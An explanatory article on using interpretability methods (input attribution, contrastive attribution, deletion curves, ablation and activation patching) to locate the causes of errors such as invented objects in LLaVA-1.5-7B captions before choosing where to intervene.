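# Using Interpretability to Decide Where to Intervene in a Model

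## Why diagnose a model's error before mitigating it

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, including which parts of the input mattered, what the internal states represent, and which components contributed to the result. Researchers have mostly pursued it to understand models, but it may also help developers fix them. When a model keeps making the same mistake, a developer has to decide what to change, and an explanation of the mistake might show where. Whether it does in practice has to be tested, and most of the evidence comes from small open models.

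Hallucination is model output that the input or the facts do not support. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 that describes pictures. Given a photograph of a kitchen with a refrigerator and a sink, the model correctly mentions the refrigerator, but then mentions an oven, which the human annotations for the photograph do not list.

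The error could have several causes. The model may have mentioned an oven because kitchens usually have one, without using the image. The part that processes the image may have mistaken a cabinet for an oven. Or the training captions may have named things that their pictures did not show. Each cause calls for a fix in a different place, and a fix in the wrong place may do nothing, or may remove this oven from the output without correcting the cause.

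### The five steps

Mitigation is any change intended to reduce how often a model makes a given error. A pipeline that bases mitigation on a diagnosis works as follows.

1. Define the error so that a program can count it. For invented objects the usual measure is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with the annotated ones. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are invented. If a caption mentions a refrigerator, a sink, a table and a non-existent oven, it counts as a failure for CHAIRs, and one of its four mentions counts against CHAIRi. Every later step inherits the faults of this definition. If the annotators overlooked a real oven, CHAIR records a correct caption as an error.
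2. Attribute the error. An attribution is a score for how much one input or one component contributed to a given output. Naming the internal components responsible for a behaviour is called localisation.
3. Select an intervention site, the place where the developer will make the change. The obvious choice is whatever scored highest, but that is a choice and it can be a bad one.
4. Intervene there.
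5. Measure the error again, and with it everything else the change might have disturbed. In the kitchen example one version of the repair removed the oven and introduced a different unsupported object. Another removed the oven cleanly but left a shorter and less fluent caption. A model that mentions nothing invents nothing, so a lower error count means little until one knows what the model stopped doing.

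### The parts of a transformer

LLaVA's language model is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A visual encoder also converts the photograph into image tokens, which join the prompt's text tokens in a single sequence. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B).

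The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer adds to this vector without replacing it, and does so twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block. Leaving out normalisation, with $x^{l}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$:

$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_{l,h}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_{l}(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

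An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token so far a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted average of what it reads at those tokens to the current position. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. An MLP block, also called a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns in the residual stream and the second writes associated content back. Each unit inside the block is called a neuron. Since only the heads carry information between positions, anything the caption takes from the photograph has to pass through some of them.

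After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The log probability is the natural logarithm of $p(v)$. Suppose a researcher switches off one head and the probability of "oven" falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The log probability then falls from −1.61 to −3.00, a change of −1.39. Logs are convenient because they add up: the log probability of a word made of several tokens is the sum over those tokens.

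Attribution to components is feasible because the final vector in the residual stream is a sum, so one can split a logit, at least approximately, into a share from each head and each MLP block. But later components also take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so ablating a component (setting its output to zero or to its average) changes the behaviour of everything downstream as well. If two heads both carry the information that the room is a kitchen, each may contribute a good deal to the "oven" logit, yet removing either alone may change very little. A developer needs to know a site's leverage, meaning how much the error changes when one intervenes there, which can differ from how much the site contributed.

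### Where a developer can intervene

The kinds of intervention site range from the prompt to the training data. The right-hand column lists possible interventions for the oven example, some of them speculative.

| Site | What the developer changes | A possible use on the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | The prompt or the image | Crop the region that prompts the word |
| Next-token logits | The scores of chosen words during writing | Penalise object words when the model attends little to the image |
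| Attention head | The output or the weights of one head | Retrain heads whose attention leaves the image |
| Layer | The residual stream at one depth | Add a direction associated with well-supported captions |
| SAE feature | The strength of one learned direction | Turn down a direction for kitchen appliances |
| Weights | Chosen matrices, with the rest fixed | Weaken the association between kitchens and ovens |
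| Training signal | The examples or the objective | Drop captions that name unseen objects |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations (the model's internal states during a run) from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the activations, often one that matches a concept people can name. Adding or removing such a direction while the model runs is called steering. Unlike a change to the weights, steering ends when the developer turns it off.

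*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) is the most systematic attempt to organize this work, with a tagged collection of over 200 papers. It starts with the objects one can examine inside a language model, such as attention heads, neurons, the residual stream and SAE features, then sorts the methods into "localizing" and "steering".

There are six ways to localise an error in a model. Magnitude analysis ranks components by the size of their weights or activations, and causal attribution changes a component and measures the effect on the output. Gradient detection computes how sensitive the output is to a component, and probing trains a small classifier to read a property off an internal state. Vocabulary projection translates an internal state into vocabulary words, and circuit discovery traces a connected subnetwork. Causal attribution gives the strongest evidence about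 a single component, but the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of components. Ablating LLaVA's heads one at a time takes 1,024 runs per example, so people often draw up a shortlist first with a method that needs less compute.

The survey groups steering methods into three families: scaling or replacing an activation, retraining only selected weights, and adding a direction. Its "Improve" category covers the purposes of alignment, capability and efficiency. The survey systematically covers only dense language models, so it does not include captioning models like LLaVA, although the same methods apply to them.

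This scheme has no separate step for choosing where to intervene, so steering acts on whatever localisation found. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the field has no agreed benchmark for localisation methods, which makes it hard to tell whether the components a method picks out are the best ones to act on, and that many interventions rely on a single method. They are stricter about the final check, and in a longer version of the survey they propose pairing every measure of success with a measure of damage. For example, they would pair a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests with a test of whether it has begun to refuse harmless ones.

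### Mitigation without a diagnosis

A developer can also try to remove the oven from the caption without finding out why the model mentioned it. This is black-box mitigation, which means choosing a fix based only on the model's inputs and outputs. The developer could add a line to the prompt telling the model to mention only visible objects. They could filter the output by running an object detector over the same photograph and deleting any sentence that the detector's results don't support. Or they could collect and correct a few thousand bad captions, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the corrections.

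In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the drawbacks of using such methods for safety. Simple filters take little computation but are brittle, while better ones add computation and delay. Filters don't change the underlying model, and anyone with an open model's weights can remove the filter. Prompting is one of the easiest controls to apply and often outperforms more invasive methods, but its effect can weaken over a long conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model, but later training on an unrelated task can bring back the suppressed behaviour. Filtering the training data changes the model more deeply but costs far more, because it requires training a model on the filtered data.

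When one of these methods fails, the developer doesn't learn why. If the model keeps inventing ovens despite the new instruction, the developer learns little more than that the instruction was not enough. Barez and colleagues still regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right because a developer can use a diagnosis to decide what to include in a fine-tuning set.

Mitigation is "black-box" here if it does not use an explanation of the error, whether or not it needs access to the inside of the model. Fine-tuning on corrected captions therefore counts as black-box, even though it needs the weights and may change every parameter. Conversely, some explanations can be produced with only query access. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, describe attribution methods that alter the input and observe how the output changes. For example, one can mask part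 of the photograph, ask for a new caption and see whether it still mentions the oven. Barez and colleagues instead classify methods by whether they inspect or manipulate activations, so the masking experiment would be black-box under their definition. Judging whether diagnosis helps requires classifying mitigation by whether it uses an explanation, because a comparison based on access could credit the explanation with gains that come merely from having the weights.

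### Why a diagnosis might help, and what has to be true

Diagnosing an error first can make the change to the model smaller. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new faults, whereas a developer who knows which components produce a behaviour can alter those and leave the rest unchanged. They call such repairs "not yet fully practical". In the LLaVA work, the targeted components were 32 of 1,024 heads.

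Smaller changes to a model do not necessarily have fewer side effects. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which changing a very small number of neurons substantially degraded a model's overall language performance. The damage depends less on how many parameters are changed than on what else the model uses them for.

A diagnosis might also reduce the number of corrected examples needed for training, because training would no longer have to locate the fault. The closest evidence in Orgad and colleagues comes from robot learning. A 2025 project scored each training demonstration for its influence on the result, discarded the harmful ones and reached state-of-the-art performance with 33% of the original data. This shows that a diagnosis can identify bad data, but not that a captioning model would need fewer corrections.

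The most attractive reason to diagnose an error first, and probably the hardest to establish, is that the fix may also work on cases the developer never tested. Fine-tuning on corrected kitchen captions may teach the model only about kitchens. If the model invents objects because certain attention heads stop using the image partway through a caption, repairing those heads should also help when it invents a towel in a bathroom or a boat on a beach. A wrong diagnosis gives no reason to expect the fix to carry over.

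These hopes are justified only if three claims are true, and a study can support one of them without providing evidence about the others.

The attribution must be faithful, meaning that it matches what actually changes the model's output. Orgad and colleagues would test this by changing the components that the explanation identifies and checking whether the predicted effect occurs and unrelated behaviour stays the same. A convincing attribution can fail this test. For example, a heat map that highlights the kitchen counter may suggest that the model mistook the counter for an oven, but if the caption still mentions an oven when the counter is covered, that explanation is wrong.

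Intervening at the chosen site must affect the error more than intervening at a site picked without the diagnosis. Almost any sufficiently rough intervention will change how often a model invents objects, if only because the model says less. A random-site control is therefore informative: the researcher applies the same intervention to randomly chosen sites of the same number and kind. Sandhu and colleagues ran this control for the heads they chose. It is also useful to compare against a fixed default, such as always adapting the same layers. Even a faithful diagnosis can fail these comparisons, because an accurate account of what caused an error may point to a place where nothing useful can be changed.

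The result must also beat a black-box alternative. Even if the attribution is faithful and the selected heads do better than random ones, a sentence in the prompt, or ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, might remove as many ovens with less effort. Orgad and colleagues object that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, and their checklist for new work includes beating prompting and fine-tuning. They concede that many lines of interpretability research do not yet have decisive evidence of this kind.

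## Measuring which inputs drove an output

Attribution usually starts with the input, since that is the part of the process a developer can read. Suppose a model answers a question from ten retrieved passages and gets a date wrong. An input attribution scores each passage, or each word, for how much it contributed to the wrong date. The main methods differ in how much model access and computation they need, and they can score the same input differently.

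### Deletion and gradients

The most direct method is to delete one part of the input, run the model again and see how much less probable the wrong answer has become. Researchers call this leave-one-out. With $x$ for the full input, $y$ for the answer and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the input without part $i$, the score is

$$a_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

One run on the shortened input gives the probability of the original answer, so the model does not have to generate a new one. Scoring $n$ parts takes $n+1$ runs and needs only the model's log probabilities. Scoring 2,000 tokens separately takes 2,001 runs, while scoring ten passages takes 11, so people often delete whole sentences or passages.

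Gradient times input is much cheaper. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount, and one forward and one backward pass through the model give it for every token at once. The method multiplies the vector $x_i$ that represents token $i$ by the gradient of the answer's logit $q$:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y \mid x) \cdot x_i$$

Gradient-times-input multiplies a token's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector, which requires access to the model's weights. If the model were linear, the product would be exactly the effect of setting the vector to zero, so the method can be seen as a quick estimate of the effect of deleting the token.

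Gradient times input can badly misestimate how much an input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. A model's output may be similarly flat when the model is already very confident in a wrong answer.

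Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They can check the approximation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

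The choice of baseline affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for pictures and all-zero vectors for text, although no real text corresponds to all-zero vectors. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline however much it affects the output, so the scores can miss a black oven door that the model relied on.

Completeness also leaves open how to divide the credit. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller number limits the output all along the path. Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs, give each input one half. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, since setting either to zero brings the output to zero. Sundararajan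 and colleagues concede that preferring integrated gradients to Shapley values here is somewhat subjective. They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to meet certain natural requirements, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports this and shows that integrated gradients is the only method that meets certain other sets of requirements.

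### Attention weights

Attention weights look like a free attribution, because the model computes them anyway during a single run. For one head, with $q$ now standing for a vector computed from the current token and $K$ and $V$ for matrices computed from the tokens it can read, the output is

$$\mathrm{head} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of $q$. The softmax produces the weights. What the head passes on also depends on $V$, so it may put a large weight on a token and take almost nothing from it. After a few layers, a word's position also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other words. And in a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B someone has to decide which of the 1,024 heads to look at, or how to average them.

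Jain and Wallace (2019) started the best-known dispute over attention with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but the researchers found other weights, mostly on "was", that left the prediction unchanged.

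Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one review at a time, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole adversarial models to keep the predictions while moving the attention, and found that the attention could not move as far. They then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, out of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. But on hospital records of anaemia, it did just as well with the adversarial weights as with the originals.

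The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. The 2019 experiments do not transfer directly to transformers, where information can take many more routes. A developer can reasonably use attention as a hint about where information may be flowing, then check by deleting the input in question.

| Method | Access | Runs to score $n$ parts | A common way to fail |
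|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log probabilities | $n+1$ forward | Misses duplicated evidence |
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gives zero where the output is flat |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Varies with the baseline |
| Attention weights | Internal states | 1 forward | Ignores what the head takes from a token |

### Why this answer and not another

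These methods can explain any number the model produces, and the choice of number may matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose the prompt is "This is a photo of a kitchen. Does it contain an oven? Answer yes or no." The model wrongly says yes, and deleting parts of the prompt gives these invented logits:

| Prompt | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Without "Answer yes or no" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
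| Without "This is a photo of a kitchen" | 4.2 | 4.7 |

If the question is why the model said "yes", the instruction scores 4.0 and the kitchen sentence only 0.8. But the instruction raises "yes" and "no" equally. A contrastive attribution asks why the model preferred the target $y$ to an alternative $f$, called the foil, and scores the change in the gap between them:

$$a_i^{*} = \big[q(y \mid x) - q(f \mid x)\big] - \big[q(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) - q(f \mid x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

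Now the instruction scores 0 and the kitchen sentence scores 1.5. Without that sentence the model would have said "no".

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to text classifiers, and *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended it to next-word prediction in language models. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Plain gradient times input tends to credit the last word, "from", which mostly determines the grammar. When the contrastive version was used to explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", it highlighted "dog". When the alternative was "walking", it highlighted "stop".

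To check this more widely, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, such as "teenagers" requiring "themselves". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (2021), contrastive scores found the deciding word more reliably than plain scores, which did not always beat random numbers. This tests whether the scores match what a linguist would expect, which is weaker evidence than a match with what the model does. In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The contrastive version improved accuracy over the plain one by more when GPT-2's prediction was wrong (2.5 percentage points) than when it was correct (0.75). But accuracy with contrastive explanations was still only 52.3% on the wrong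 predictions, barely above chance, and these errors are what a developer would want to understand.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies contrastive attribution to current language models' failures on realistic benchmarks, with the wrong token as the target and a plausible alternative as the foil. If a model gives the wrong date, the correct date is the obvious foil. Choosing a foil is harder when a caption mentions an oven that isn't in the image, because the caption could have named another object or ended there, and each alternative may give a different explanation.

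### When two passages contain the same error

Suppose passages A and B state the same wrong fact, and the model repeats it. The wrong answer has a log probability of −0.2, which is a probability of 82%. Removing either passage alone lowers the log probability to −0.3, or 74%. Removing both lowers it to −3.0, or 5%.

Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B a score of 0.1 each, although together they account for a drop of 2.8, so it identifies neither as a cause. It may even identify the wrong passage, because if removing a harmless passage C happened to lower the log probability to −0.35 by changing the layout of the prompt, C would rank first.

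Shapley values handle this case better. Removing A first causes a drop of 0.1, and removing it after B causes a drop of 2.7, so the average for A is 1.4, as it is for B. The method needs more runs because it has to test combinations. Testing every pair takes 45 extra runs for ten passages and 4,950 for a hundred. Finding passages that state the same fact and deleting them together takes fewer runs, but it only works if the developer recognises the duplicates.

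*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes the same failure in systems that select sentences for a model to read. If an equivalent sentence is already present, adding another changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores it as irrelevant. In the paper's adversarial example, the selection becomes nearly random.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* supplies a model with documents found for the question, but the model may still answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) studies where the claims in such answers come from. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Removing the whole context did better, scoring between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, which fits a simple model to many random deletions, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, even with 64 deletions per claim. According to the paper, a model can often reproduce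 the same answer from another source or from memory, so removing the source it used lowers the answer's score only a little.

Some benchmarks make this problem look rarer than it is. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a procedure that masks each element of a page in turn and discards questions for which no single element clearly matters. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. A method that scores well on the remaining questions has therefore been tested on fewer of the cases where deletion fails.

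### Testing a ranking with deletion curves

A deletion curve tests whether an attribution is faithful. One ranks the parts of the input by score, removes the top $k$ together and measures how far the log probability of the original output falls:

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x^{(k)})\Big]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without those $k$ parts and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the output. A good ranking makes the curve rise quickly, so the area under it is large. Some papers plot the remaining probability instead, so a smaller area is better. Removing the parts together can expose the problem with duplicated passages. If a ranking starts with A and B, the curve is only 0.1 at $k=1$ but reaches 2.8 at $k=2$ (treating the answer as one token).

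*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies these curves to chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. Earlier steps become input to later ones, so one can attribute each step to the prompt and the steps before it. The paper's method, AttriCoT, deletes each unit (typically a paragraph of reasoning or a sentence of the prompt) in turn, records the change in the log probability of each later unit, and fits a linear model to the results. In the method's basic form, each fitted score equals the drop in a later unit's log probability when one earlier unit is deleted.

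The researchers tested four open reasoning models from 2025, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each step, they removed up to 20% of the preceding units. The table gives the areas for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Thought Anchors also deletes one unit at a time, but it measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The prompting rows give results from asking a language model to rank the units. The attention method sets the attention on a unit to zero in one layer.

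| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors, better version | 195.6 | 161.3 |
| Prompting, best version | 135.8 | 72.1 |
| Attention method, best version | 107.1 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT beat these alternatives in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles, where Thought Anchors led AttriCoT by 292.4 to 291.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

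The test favours AttriCoT because the method and the curve both delete units and measure the same log probability. At $k=1$ no other ranking can beat AttriCoT's, since it puts first whichever unit causes the largest drop when deleted alone. The evidence that it finds the right units therefore comes from larger $k$, where the units could have interacted. Wei and colleagues also doubled the number of runs by deleting random pairs, which raised the first figure in the table only from 231.0 to 232.4. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, so a sample of 100 would include any particular pair of duplicates about 2% of the time.

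*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports a similar test of a method that traces influence through the intermediate steps. The test used 500 examples from two datasets, with Llama 3 8B (2024) and Qwen 3 8B (2025). The method outperformed five existing attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

A more basic objection to deletion, both as a method and as a test, is that a model's score may drop merely because the altered input looks unlike anything in its training, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017. A chain of thought with a fifth of its steps missing is unusual text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and that training has prepared the model for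 the altered inputs those interventions produce. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and ordinary deletion fails the second.

### Sanity checks and later evaluations

Researchers first found many of these problems in image classifiers, where they display attributions as heat maps called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that barely changes in these tests cannot help anyone debug the model.

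Plain gradients passed the test of randomising the model's weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight in Inception v3 (2015) was randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a model. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for genuine explanations.

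*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Passing is a low bar because it shows only that a map responds to the model.

In 2023, researchers ran a harder test in which they knew the right answer. They planted triggers (small patterns that made the network give a chosen label) in image classifiers and checked whether 16 saliency methods from a standard software library highlighted them. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time. But when the researchers measured the distance between each map and the trigger's true position, all but one of the methods almost always did worse than a blank map. The exception was occlusion, a form of deletion that covers patches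 of the image and runs the network again. This measure can penalize a map that points a person to the trigger without covering it exactly. Even so, the blank map is easy to beat, since highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough.

Work on language models has since moved towards comparing attribution scores with measured effects. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four faithfulness tests to six models, including deletion curves and a test of whether the top-ranked tokens are enough to preserve the output, but it uses only seven prompts. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied SAE features instead of input tokens. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, agreed fairly well with the other attribution methods, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but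 all of them agreed poorly with the effects of ablating or steering the features. The attributions came from small classifiers, while the effects came from the language model itself, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, checking one attribution method against another is a poor substitute for testing an intervention.

Attribution can still be useful without passing every test. *LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find the tokens in an answer that matter most to its factual content, then examines the model's internal states at those tokens for signs of hallucination. The paper reports the best results to date on eight benchmarks. However, detecting hallucinations does not require knowing how to stop them.

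### From an input to an intervention site

Suppose a developer has established that a wrong date came from passages A and B. If the passages are faulty, the input is a good place to intervene, and the developer can correct or remove them. But the passages may be accurate and give the date of a book's first edition when the user asked about the second. Then the fault lies in how the model uses them. An attention head may copy whichever date appears most often, or an MLP block may fail to distinguish the two editions. Removing the passages could have the same effect on the answer in either case, so the attribution doesn't show whether to change the head or the MLP block.

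The oven in LLaVA's caption of the kitchen photograph raises the same difficulty. If covering the counter removes the oven from the caption, the visual encoder may have represented the counter as an oven, or the language model may have inferred a nearby oven from a correctly represented counter. To find out which, a developer has to change the model's internal states while keeping the photograph the same.

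## Tracing an error to components inside the model

To find the heads and MLP blocks that carried a wrong date from the retrieved passages to the answer, a developer changes one internal state at a time and measures the effect on the answer. Besides ablation, they can use activation patching, which replaces the state with the corresponding one from another run, or attribution patching, which estimates the results of activation patching with fewer runs.

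### Ablation

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used ablation to look for the source of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had the model describe 1,500 photographs from COCO, a collection with human annotations, and marked each object word in the captions as correct or hallucinated. They then set one component's output to zero, gave the model the same photograph and the caption it had already written, and recorded how much less probable each hallucinated word became. With $v$ for the photograph, $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the caption up to word $t$ and $H$ for the caption's $m$ hallucinated words, the influence score of component $c$ is

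$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in H}\Big[P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - P_{\setminus c}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $P_{\setminus c}$ is the probability with the component switched off. A positive score means that the component made the hallucinated words more probable. Keeping the caption fixed matters, because a model that wrote a new caption after each ablation might never reach the point where it could say "oven". It also means that one run scores every word in the caption.

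Yang and colleagues first switched off whole blocks. Removing all the heads in a layer had about 3.5 times the average effect of removing an MLP block, although the MLP blocks have twice as many parameters. They then scored the 1,024 heads individually.

Setting a head's output to zero can exaggerate the head's importance. Part of what a head adds to the residual stream may be nearly the same for every input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Zeroing the output removes the constant along with the information about this photograph, while replacing the output with an average keeps the constant. The choice hardly mattered here, since both methods ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.96).

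### Separating the error from everything else

A head can score highly because the model needs it to write anything at all. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the same score for the correct object words and subtracted it:

$$I_h^{\text{contrastive}} = I_h^{\text{hallucinated}} - I_h^{\text{correct}}$$

Three invented heads show the difference.

| Head | Effect on hallucinated words | Effect on correct words | Contrastive score |
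|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Head A has the highest raw score, but switching it off would lower the probability of the refrigerator almost as much as that of the oven. Head B has the highest contrastive score. Real scores are much smaller, and most of LLaVA's heads score between −0.01 and 0.01. When Yang and colleagues intervened on the heads ranked highest by each score, hallucination fell considerably more with the contrastive score.

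The score has a weakness, because a drop in probability depends on the starting probability. Suppose a head doubles the probability of every object word. Switching it off might lower a correct word from 0.8 to 0.4 and a hallucinated one from 0.2 to 0.1. The contrastive score is then −0.3, so the head appears to protect against hallucination even though it doubles both probabilities. With log probabilities, both drops would be 0.69 and the score would be zero. Yang and colleagues also tried log probabilities and got a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.89.

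The heads Yang and colleagues found are mostly in the middle and later layers, and give text 4.75 times as much attention as the image. Heavy attention to text isn't enough to identify them, because head 4 in layer 31 also attends mostly to text and has no particular effect on hallucination. The researchers suggest that such heads keep the text fluent, and therefore treat heavy attention to text as a symptom and use the ablation score to identify the heads.

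### Activation patching

Ablation shows that a head matters but not what information it supplies. To test whether a head carries the date, a developer can use a second prompt that differs only in the date.

1. Run the model on the original prompt, in which the passages give 1987, and record a score $M$, such as the logit of "1987" minus the logit of "1992".
2. Change the date in the passages to 1992, run the model again and save the output of every head.
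3. Run the original prompt once more, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far $M$ has moved, then repeat for the next head.

With $a_c$ for the component's state on the original prompt $x$ and $a_c'$ for its state on the altered prompt $x'$, the effect is

$$\Delta_c = M(x;\, a_c \leftarrow a_c') - M(x)$$

Dividing the change in $M$ from patching by $M(x') - M(x)$ expresses it as a share of the change from altering the prompt. Suppose $M$ is 3.0 on the original prompt and −3.0 on the altered one, and patching one head lowers it from 3.0 to 1.2. The head accounts for 1.8 of the 6.0, or 30%. The shares for different components need not add up to 100%, because the components interact.

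The developer can also patch in the other direction, copying a state from the original run into the altered one. This tests whether the head is enough to bring 1987 back, whereas the first direction tests whether the model needs the head to produce 1987. If two heads carry the date and either is enough, patching one of them will have little effect in the first direction and a large effect in the second, so it is worth patching in both directions.

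Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that doesn't need a carefully written second prompt. Instead, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the words that name the subject, so the model can no longer answer. They then restore one clean state $a_{l,i}$, at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and see how much of the answer's probability returns:

$$\mathrm{effect}_{l,i} = P(y \mid x_{\text{noised}},\, a_{l,i} \text{ restored}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{noised}})$$

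Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" at a probability of 0.9, and adding noise to "Colosseum" lowers that probability to 0.1. If restoring the middle layers' state at the last token of "Colosseum" raises it to 0.6, the effect of restoring that state is 0.5. Researchers developed this method, called causal tracing, to find where language models store facts, and later tested whether it also shows where to edit them. Its drawback is that the noise puts the model in states that ordinary text may never produce.

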